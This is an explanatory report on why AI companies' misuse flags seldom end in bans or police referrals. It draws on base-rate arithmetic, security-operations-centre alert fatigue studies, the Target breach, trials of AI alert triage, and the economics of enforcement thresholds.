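# Why detecting AI misuse often does not lead to enforcement

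## How a warning sign becomes an enforcement action

AI companies use automated systems to scan what people type into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the images they upload, for signs that a user is planning violence, running a scam or looking for sexual images of children. These systems flag far more activity than staff review, and only a fraction of what staff review leads to a closed account or a report to the police.

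Most warnings may be false alarms, which would leave little to enforce. Or many may be correct, but the company, or the police after it, lacks the staff, incentive or persistence to act on them. Better detectors help with false alarms but may do almost nothing about a failure to act. Banks, corporate security teams and police forces have faced the same problem for decades, and have a longer record of it than AI companies do.

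### From flag to follow-through

A case passes through roughly six stages: flag, triage, human review, decision, ban or referral, and follow-through. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles most of these stages, focusing mainly on violence.

A *flag*, which computer-security staff call an alert, is an automatic mark on an account, message or transaction that a system judges suspicious. OpenAI's flags come from several kinds of tool. Classifiers are programs that sort text or images into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Reasoning models are language models that work through a passage before giving a verdict. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and blocklists are lists of forbidden items. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists user reports as a way to start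 a case. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes the same two routes, automated tools and user reports, in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

*Triage* means sorting flags by urgency and deciding which to examine, set aside or close. OpenAI does not present triage as a separate step, but it described a form of it in 2025, when it wrote that it routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others into "specialized pipelines", where a small team reads them.

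Human review comes next. Trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time, because, as OpenAI concedes, an automated system can pick up a worrying signal without grasping intent. For example, a novelist and a stalker may type similar sentences. It is not entirely clear how many flags staff review. The April post states that trained personnel assess an account or conversation when a system flags it, but the moderation page, which OpenAI updated a week later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". The second wording allows for flags that nobody opens, and is probably the safer one to rely on. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the material.

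The reviewer then dismisses the flag or moves it down the queue if it seems harmless or low-risk, or passes it to someone else if it needs a closer look. The reviewer may also find a violation serious enough for an *account ban*, which is when the company closes a user's account for breaking its rules. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Companies can also impose milder penalties. Anthropic, for example, lists warnings and suspensions alongside termination.

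Some penalties take effect without human review. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT can automatically end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. An automatic penalty takes no staff time, but it has to be mild because a system that cannot determine intent will impose it on some people who did nothing wrong.

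In "a limited subset of cases", where reviewers see indicators of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the level of risk against structured criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. The decision to pass a case to police or another authority is called a *referral*. OpenAI says that its criteria are flexible, so a user need not have stated the target, means and timing of an attack. It also says that mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. A ban can therefore close a case that the police know nothing about, as happened before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

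*Follow-through* is what happens after a case is confirmed or referred: investigation, arrest, prosecution, or keeping a banned user out. The company depends on other people at this stage. One Florida case from 2026 reached sentencing. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with a gun outside her gym. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the *Palm Beach Post* and the arrest warrant, OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chats with text messages the man had sent the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, the first two with an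 ankle monitor.

The case passed through an automated system, a review team, a federal agency, a local sheriff and a court, and it could have ended at any of these stages. The evidence was also unusually good, with a deadline, a place, and a second set of messages that detectives could check against the first. Cases like this one become known because they succeed, while those that stall at the second or third stage leave no court file, so a handful of arrests can't be used to estimate the success rate.

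### The chain as a product

The stages multiply:

**Enforced cases = real misuse × share flagged × share reviewed × share acted on × share followed through**

Each share is a fraction of the real cases left after the previous stage. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service, and the company flags 90% of them, reviews half of those, acts on half of what it reviews, and sees a fifth of those actions through to a lasting result. That leaves 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 45 cases with a lasting result. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below unless a source is named.) Although no single share looks scandalous, more than 95% of the misuse leads to no lasting result.

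Under this formula, improving a stage that already works well can raise the yield only slightly, however much a company spends on it. Perfect flagging would raise the share flagged from 90% to 100% and the yield from 45 to 50, while raising follow-through from 20% to 40% would double the yield to 90.

Flagging limits which cases the later stages can act on. OpenAI has said that in its child-safety work, expert human review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". If the classifier misses a user and nobody outside the company reports them, the case never reaches those stages.

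Real organisations have a fixed number of staff, so the shares treated as constant so far fall when more cases arrive than staff can handle. A team of investigators might have time to follow through on 50 confirmed cases a month. If the earlier stages send it 60 cases, it completes 50, or 83%. If a better detector and a faster review team then send it 600, the team still completes only 50, so the improvements add no completed cases and the share followed through drops to 8%. The other 550 go stale or join a *backlog*, the pile of flags or reports that nobody has yet examined.

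Applying the formula to an actual company requires a count at every stage, and the public counts are scattered. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement did not give the number of users or conversations behind that figure, or the number of arrests or charges that followed. The figure therefore supplies only one term from the middle of the formula, and the others are missing. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo found no list of the metrics it will contain and no commitment to publish the number of bans.

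### Base rate, precision and recall

The product covers only real misuse, but reviewers also have to open flags on innocent people, which can take up nearly all of their time. Three quantities determine how large this burden is.

The *base rate* is the share of all accounts or events that really are misuse. *Recall* is the share of real misuse that gets flagged (the "share flagged" in the formula). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are misuse. People often call both recall and precision "accuracy", which causes most of the confusion.

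Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 of them misuses it. That makes 1,000 misusing accounts and 9,999,000 others. A detector catches 90% of the misusing accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Misusing accounts | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

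Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 0.9%, since just 900 of the 100,890 flagged accounts belong to misusers. A reviewer who opens a hundred flags at random will find about one misuser on average. The detector correctly clears 99% of innocent accounts, but there are so many of them that the remaining 1% far outnumber the misusers.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-flag rate *f* (the share of innocent accounts that the detector wrongly flags):

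**precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)**

When misuse is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-flag rate, *f*. For half of the flags in this example to be right, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent account in 11,000. Perfect recall with *f* still at 1% would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%.

A classifier that wrongly flags only one innocent message in 10,000 can still flag about 1% of innocent users at least once, if the typical user sends 100 messages and the errors are independent. A company's false-flag rate therefore depends greatly on whether it judges single messages or whole accounts. OpenAI says it is training ChatGPT to recognize patterns across long conversations, since a message that looks harmless alone can mean something else in a series. An alarming message should likewise often look innocent when read with the rest of the conversation.

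The classic treatment of this problem is a computer security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). It opens with a medical example that uses nearly the same numbers. A test is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

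Axelsson then applied the reasoning to software that watches computers for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be. Missing some of the intrusion records mattered much less. When Axelsson cut the share detected from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that were real fell from 66% to 58%. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise an attack.

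Axelsson also thought that a security officer who finds nothing behind most alarms will learn to ignore all of them, even when there are few enough to check. Nobody had tested this conjecture in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

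The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. He compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors and found that several raised false alarms at ten to a thousand times the rate he could accept, while some of the systems that looked for known patterns of attack came close to meeting the requirement. He added that proving detectors could never meet it would take as much work as proving they could. The 1-in-10,000 base rate in the example above is also uncertain. The true rate of misuse on an AI service surely differs between fraud, threats and child abuse, and a rate ten times higher would raise precision from 0.9% to about 8%.

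Later researchers looked for ways to manage the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals as a middle course. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher and colleagues urged researchers to study false alarms as closely as successful detections.

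### Many flags are not the same as good signal

Suppose the company in the example announced that it had flagged about 100,000 accounts and banned 900. Those 900 were all the misusers the detector found, so the company was right to clear the other 99%. If the detector's precision had been 90%, however, the same announcement would mean that the company had ignored some 90,000 real offenders. Because the ratio of bans to flags is the same in both cases, a large gap between flags and enforcement is weak evidence that a company is unwilling to enforce.

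Low precision is a weakness of detection, even though the harm appears later, when reviewers have more flags than they can check. If the company's reviewers can open 10,000 of the 100,890 flags and choose them at random, they will find about 89 misusers. Suppose the company then makes the detector more sensitive, which raises recall from 90% to 95% but doubles the false-flag rate to 2%. There are now about 201,000 flags, and the same 10,000 reviews find about 47 misusers, roughly half as many as before, even though the detector flags more of them. Reviewing the most suspicious flags first would catch more misusers than choosing at random, but only if the detector's scores help show which flags are worse.

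Precision can also improve without reducing recall. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which fits OpenAI's statement that the likelihood about doubled. Reviewers could clear the queue in about half the time, or use the saved hours to review flags that previously went unread. Whether hiring more reviewers would have helped more depends on how much of the queue the existing ones were already getting through.

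Early users of the classifier reported different measures that are easy to confuse. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This precision is far higher than 0.9%, but it covers only the high-confidence flags. SafetyKit reported recall, finding that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. That figure depends on both the accuracy of the flags and the company's decisions about them, so without a separate count of the correct flags, nobody can tell whether the other three quarters were flagged by mistake or treated leniently.

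Threats of violence are harder to score. A reviewer can usually tell what an image depicts, but cannot tell from a chat alone whether its author means to hurt anyone. OpenAI's reviewers must judge both whether a user broke the rules and whether the user may carry out an attack. Users who may attack are far less common than users who break the rules, so a batch of flags that is precise enough to justify bans can be much too imprecise to send to the police.

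## How human reviewers cope with more alerts than they can examine

Reviewers must read every flag, and each can close only a limited number a day. If a company's systems raise 2,500 flags a day and its 50 reviewers can each close 40, or 2,000 in total, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 15,000 after 30 days. If the reviewers always take the oldest flag first, a flag that arrives on the thirtieth day waits seven and a half days. By the ninetieth day the wait is more than three weeks, which may be too long if the flagged user has threatened to kill someone by the end of the month.

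Such a backlog keeps growing unless something changes. The company would need 63 reviewers to keep pace with new flags, or 75 to also clear the backlog within a month. Alternatively, the existing staff could keep pace by working faster. Reviewing 40 flags in an eight-hour day allows 12 minutes for each, and everyone would have to cut that to just over nine and a half. Managers find this option tempting because they can do it without requesting money or announcing a change.

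The other options all leave some flags unread by a human. If 25 of each day's 2,500 flags are correct, reviewing 2,000 at random would reach about 20 of them.

The company can raise the threshold, the score at which its system flags an account. If the 500 lowest-scoring flags contain only two of the 25 real cases, reviewers now reach the other 23, which is more than they would reach by choosing flags at random. But the system no longer flags the two lost cases, so they are missing from the backlog and the company appears to have caught up.

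Reviewing a random sample of flags misses more real cases than reviewing the highest scores first, five a day instead of two. But it lets the company estimate how many it misses, because the unread flags should contain real cases at about the same rate as the read ones. The company could also combine the methods, using most of its reviews on the highest scores and about a hundred a day on a random sample of the rest.

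Reviewers who close flags in bulk group those that share a pattern, read a few and dismiss the whole group. This saves time when an overly broad rule flags every mention of a violent video game, but it also dismisses any real threat that matches the pattern. Reviewers can also automate the work by having software read the flags. Software can process any number of them, but it may repeat one mistake thousands of times.

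Overloaded staff often start taking shortcuts without anyone deciding that they should. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on the tool's severity score. Attackers can escape notice as a result.

### What the alerts turn out to be

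A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and examines the alerts. Researchers have studied several of these teams from the inside, but nobody outside the AI companies has been able to study those companies' reviewers in the same way.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". That was one person's estimate, and it did not mean that the detectors were wrong 99 times in 100. Interviewees separated two things when the researchers asked what they meant by a false positive.

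Most of what interviewees called false positives were *benign triggers*, alerts that fire as intended on activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, rules that detect outdated versions of Java fire constantly at companies that knowingly run them. A *false alarm*, by contrast, has no security event behind it. One customer sold a "drop table", which the analyst took to be a folding table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

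A better rule would get rid of the alerts about table sales but do little about the Java alerts. Those are already accurate, and only someone who knows the organisation can tell that they don't matter. Much of the material that AI companies flag probably resembles the Java alerts. For example, a classifier that flags a novelist's murder scene has correctly identified a description of a murder.

The interviews came from a convenience sample, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, put numbers on the same distinction. They obtained 115 million alerts that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois had logged between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the centre's records of successful attacks. About 49% were benign triggers and 27% were attacks that had failed. The researchers could not explain another 24%. Only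 0.01% belonged to attacks that had succeeded. (The counts in Yang and colleagues' slides imply that these percentages describe the 14 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, not all 115 million.)

Eleven attacks succeeded in those four years, and the researchers could match five of them to alerts in the logs. One had set off 1,101 alerts, and the others 22, 18, 12 and one. The single alert was for an insider using the centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and it was one of 24,921. Incident reports suggest that two more attacks triggered alerts whose logs are now missing. That leaves four attacks with no alert, which extra reviewers could not have found in the queue. Eleven attacks at one research centre can't give a general rate, but they show that the centre's detectors missed some attacks and that real alerts were easy to overlook in its queue.

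After the centre introduced a router that automatically discards traffic from attackers' addresses, the volume fell from about 134,000 alerts a day to about 25,000. This comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the router. At 12 minutes each, even 25,000 alerts a day would occupy 625 people working eight-hour days.

Real cases also take far longer than false ones. The centre discovered most attacks on the day they happened, but investigations then lasted 53 days on average. Over 20 years, 107 incident reports named the analysts involved, and 70 of those incidents needed two or more. So a team that improves its triage and finds more real attacks will have fewer hours left for the remaining alerts.

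### What the queue does to judgement

A reviewer who examines an alert may still make an unsound decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own workplace. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI. For each case, they had to say whether the alarm indicated a real security problem, and why.

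The analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%, but could correctly explain only 22 of those 60. In one case, eleven analysts rightly dismissed harmless traffic from software developers, but only one could say what had caused it. Several analysts said that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they had not found it in the time available. Neither confidence nor experience predicted which analysts would explain cases well.

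An analyst can be right for reasons that are hard to put into words, so the 60 correct answers still have value despite the missing explanations. Explanations matter more when someone else has to rely on the decision. A banned user may appeal, a police officer who receives a referral needs more than a reviewer's hunch, and a supervisor cannot easily check a dismissal that comes without a reason.

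The 83% may also overstate how well analysts do in their daily work. Two of the six cases were real threats, a far higher share than analysts usually see, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

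If reviewers in the opening example missed real cases at the same 30% rate, they would wrongly dismiss six of the 20 real cases they opened each day. Reading a chat differs from searching a picture, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. But the effect also appears in work closer to theirs. In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and malicious messages were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the mail than when they made up 5% or 20%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the same effect among 125 newly trained airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). They also found a partial remedy, a short session in which half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners learned whether they had been right. The screeners did better on rare threats afterwards.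 An AI company could similarly add old, confirmed cases to its queue, which would also let it measure how many its reviewers miss.

*Alert fatigue*, the growing neglect of alarms that Axelsson predicted, is a broader idea. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring it by the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in accuracy over a shift. Much of the evidence for that fall comes from analysts' own accounts, so the claim that fatigue damages judgement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the experimental evidence for the low-prevalence effect.

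Management can make analysts more likely to dismiss alerts too quickly or to escalate too many. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Centres that watch other companies' networks for a fee have the opposite incentive. One engineer said that most analysts there are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, which moves alerts from the analysts' queue to the customer's.

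### The Target breach

The theft of card data from the American retailer Target in late 2013 is the best-known case in which nobody acted on a correct warning. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives the fullest public chronology. Committee staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

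The attackers got into Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, probably on 12 November. By the end of the month they had put card-reading malware on most of Target's tills. On 30 November they installed a second program to send the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it on the nights of 2 and 3 December. Target's new detection system, made by the security company FireEye, raised an urgent alert at each installation. Target's antivirus software had already flagged suspicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The data began to leave on 2 December.

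At least two days passed between Target's first urgent alert and its first loss. According to the committee's staff, Target's security team neither reacted to the alerts nor allowed the FireEye software to delete the malware automatically. Target executives told Congress that the company learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department called. By then the thieves were well into stealing some 40 million card numbers, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers.

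Alahmadi and colleagues add that a security team in Bangalore had picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where it went no further. They suggest that staff may have distrusted the new system, and note that most centres avoid automatic responses for fear of interrupting the business over a false alarm. It is unclear from the public record whether fatigue, distrust or something else was to blame. But a more sensitive detector would have made no difference at this point, because Target's detector was already raising its most urgent kind of alert.

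Target's failure is a single case, so it cannot show how often reviewers ignore warnings. It became famous because the loss was enormous and the alerts were on file, whereas an attack that no system notices leaves no ignored warning for a committee to find.

### AI models as reviewers

Since 2025, many companies have tried to eliminate the backlog of alerts by having AI review them. AI reviewers don't get tired, and adding a thousand more takes only computing time. Capacity is then no longer the limit, so the outcome depends on how many real cases the AI dismisses.

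Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening, published between 2015 and 2026. Only a few involved trials in working security centres, and most of the rest relied on public test data or simulations. They concluded that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making" where security is critical. They also stress that dismissing a real attack can lead to unlimited damage, whereas letting a harmless alert through wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

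*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports the largest field result in recent work, from the security company Sophos. The system learns from analysts' past decisions on similar alerts. It closes alerts when it predicts with high confidence that an analyst would close them, and ranks the rest by urgency. It uses conventional machine learning, not a language model. Over six months it handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

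At this volume, even a rate that low can mean many missed alerts. In the company's earlier data, analysts had judged about 13% of alerts worth investigating. If the same share held among the 3.1 million, and the system wrongly closed 1.36% of those, it closed about 5,700 alerts worth investigating, or about 30 a day. Many would have belonged to attacks that other alerts also revealed, since a typical investigation covered five alerts. The more serious limitation is that the system learned from analysts' decisions. If analysts habitually dismiss some kind of attack, the software will learn to dismiss it too, and those dismissals will count as correct.

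*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial of an AI product that sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work unaided, to see the AI's verdicts and reasons, or to receive a queue that the AI had secretly sorted. Analysts with the AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the emails that the AI had called harmless. Bono applied this shortcut to the results afterwards.

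The headline figure is for an AI that makes no mistakes. The AI made none on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. With an AI that is right about 80% of the time and more malicious mail in the queue, the gain was 3.1 times. Analysts using this less accurate AI caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for unaided analysts, but the trial was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

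Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would notice. When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, against 17% of those working alone. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check the AI's dismissals, since they mostly agree with it. The result is at least as good an argument for having people check a sample of dismissals without seeing the AI's verdict.

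Laboratory tests of language models vary widely in size and design. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising an AI investigation on 1,247 alerts, and then tested their own design. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared several models on two small sets of alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent, a model that can run its own searches, on 794 cases. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a network of 200 staff and 166 production machines, modelled on what Google has published about its systems.

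| Test | Real attacks wrongly dismissed | False alarms correctly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common methods | 40% to 70% | over 90% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, own design | 3% | about 99% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, first set | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, second set | 1 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| *SIR-Bench* | 3% | 73% |
| Canale, model without fixed limits | 31% to 44% | 90% |

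Part of the spread comes from the models and the test cases. The worst results in the table belong to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer ones have overtaken. But Tsegai and colleagues used the same model in their own design and cut the missed attacks from 40% to 3%. They had noticed that when a search returned nothing, the AI tended to treat this as a sign of innocence, even though it might have searched in the wrong place. Asking the AI to review its own answer made the results worse, with one method correcting 16 wrong decisions but making 79 right ones wrong. In the new design, a second AI, which cannot see the first one's private reasoning, challenges each proposed decision. A third then decides, and must have stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on.

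The new design sent 18.4% of alerts to human analysts, more than any of the five methods, but 18% of the alerts in the test were real attacks, so almost all of the extra work was justified. The design also passed on about 1% of harmless alerts. In a working centre where only 0.01% of alerts were real attacks, as in the Illinois data, fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts reaching an analyst would be real, for the same reason as in the base-rate example. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test also came from two kinds of website scanning, so the 3% figure may not apply to subtler attacks.

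Canale limited in advance what the AI could decide. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 assessed only the rest. About 80% of the attacks that the system detected therefore reached a person regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the remaining 25 attacks, though it dismissed four in three new simulations. Most of the missed attacks, however, were lost before this stage. The complete system surfaced 61% of attacks, but only 17% when the attacks were of kinds its designer had not tuned it for.

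### Decisions that still wait for a person

Practitioners mostly want AI to help them rather than decide for them. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most welcomed AI for writing reports and summarising information about threats, but a majority rejected it for core decisions such as analysing an incident. They wanted people to have final responsibility when planning a response to an attack. As they imagined handing more work to AI, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that analysts would miss because they trusted the AI.

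One analyst argued that delay is more dangerous than locking an account by mistake, which is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Security chiefs told the researchers that the volume of alerts leaves them no choice. One large company already uses a language model to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places in less time than it takes to travel between them.

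The analyst's argument suggests a sensible rule, which is to automate decisions that someone can quickly undo. OpenAI's practice roughly fits this rule. ChatGPT can end a conversation by itself, but staff investigate before any report to the police. In computer security, though, companies have most readily automated dismissals. Sophos's system closes alerts before an analyst sees them, and Microsoft's product does the same with emails it classifies as harmless. Dismissals are easy to reverse in principle, but a wrongly closed alert gives no one a reason to look again, whereas a user whose account is wrongly locked will complain.

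### What AI companies disclose about their queues

An outsider could apply the arithmetic at the start of this section to an AI company if they knew how many flags it receives per day, how many reviewers it has, how many cases each reviewer closes, and how long a flag waits before someone first reads it. OpenAI's April 2026 account of its process gives none of these figures, and the "small team" the company mentioned in 2025 is not a headcount. Anthropic does not appear to publish a headcount or caseload for its reviewers either.

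Without such figures, it is hard to confirm or refute the Pulitzer Center's report of a "tiny group" that cannot keep up. A small team might be enough if it receives few flags and most are accurate, while a large team could still be weeks behind.

The most useful single number might be what Ndichu and colleagues call the *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. An AI company that reported this rate would have to say how it counts alerts closed by software. Otherwise it could report a rate of zero by letting a model dismiss everything its staff had no time to read. It would also need to publish the results of spot checks on those dismissals. A high uninvestigated rate, with many real cases among the unread alerts, would suggest that the company has too few reviewers. If the rate were low and the checks found few real cases, the problem would more likely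 be the detectors or what the company does with the cases it confirms.

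## Who pays when a flagged account is left alone

Reviewers are rarely certain what a flagged user intends, so a company has to decide how sure it must be before it blocks an account. A company that considered only its own losses would weigh the harm to itself from leaving a misuser alone against the harm to itself from blocking an innocent user.

### How sure a company needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account really is misusing the service. *H* is what it costs the company to leave a real misuser alone, and *C* is what it costs the company to block an innocent user. On average, leaving the account alone costs *p* × *H*, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

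**p × H > (1 − p) × C**

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *H*) > *C*, so the company should act once *p* is higher than

**p\* = C / (C + H)**

Suppose a bank suspects that a thief is using a customer's card. Leaving the card active will cost the bank $1,000 if the suspicion is right, and blocking it will cost $5 in staff time and annoyance if the suspicion is wrong. On average, the bank saves money by blocking any card with a chance of fraud above 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. Only 0.9% of the flags in the earlier base-rate example were correct, but at that rate this bank would still block every flagged card before anyone had looked at it.

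Suppose an advertising platform suspects an advertiser of running a scam. Banning an honest advertiser would lose the platform $950 in profit, while leaving a scammer alone would cost it $50. The threshold for a ban is therefore 950 / (950 + 50), or 95% certainty that the advertiser is a scammer.

*H* is a net figure because a misuser may also be a paying customer. The scammer in this example might cause $450 in fines and complaints but pay the platform $400. If the scammer paid $500, *H* would be negative, and a ban would lose the platform money even if it were certain of the misuse.

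The formula also leaves out any harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose each case of misuse does $1,000 of harm in total, and a wrongful block costs the company $100. The threshold then depends on how much of the harm the company itself has to bear:

| Share of the harm that the company bears | *H* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1,000 | 9% |
| Half | $500 | 17% |
| A tenth | $100 | 50% |
| A hundredth | $10 | 91% |
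| None | $0 | 100% |

The detector and the misuse are the same in every row. A company in the bottom row could have excellent evidence against thousands of accounts and still have no financial reason to close them.

Similar arithmetic applies to hiring reviewers. A 12-minute review by someone who earns $25 an hour costs $5. If 0.9% of flags are correct and each real case would do $5,000 of harm, a review prevents about $45 of harm on average. A company that bears all of that harm saves far more than it spends on the review, but a company that bears a tenth of it saves only $4.50 and loses 50 cents. A shortage of reviewers may therefore result from weak incentives rather than being a separate problem.

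Milder penalties usually have a lower *C*, and therefore a lower threshold. To use the formula, the company also needs to know *p*, but a classifier's score of 95 out of 100 can be read as a 95% chance of misuse only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.

### Card fraud

Card fraud is close to the top row of the table. A bank that stops a suspicious payment can text the customer, who confirms it and tries again a few minutes later, so a wrongful block is cheap. Leaving a thief alone is expensive, because the bank often has to refund the customer. (For some online purchases, the card networks' rules pass the loss to the shop.)

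The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish case that shows how strict the refund rule is for bank transfers and card payments that the customer did not authorise. A woman selling something online followed a fraudster's link to a copy of her bank's website and typed in her login details. The fraudster transferred about €700 out of her account. Her bank refused a refund because, it said, she had been grossly negligent.

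The court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money later, but it has to prove the negligence. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank therefore bears the loss first, and it is also the party that could have stopped the payment.

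### Payments that victims are tricked into making

Until recently, British banks had much less reason to stop a payment that the customer had approved. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send the money themselves, for example by posing as a landlord or an investment adviser. These payments are harder to block than payments on stolen cards because the victim may insist that the payment is genuine, and bank staff then have to talk them out of it, which they call "breaking the spell".

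UK consumers lost £460 million to APP scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. Firms that had signed a voluntary code on refunds, including many large banks, returned 68% of their customers' losses that year, while other firms returned 17%. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, even though the fraudster was using one of its accounts.

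In October 2024 the regulator made refunds mandatory for most domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can refuse to refund customers who were not careful enough, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

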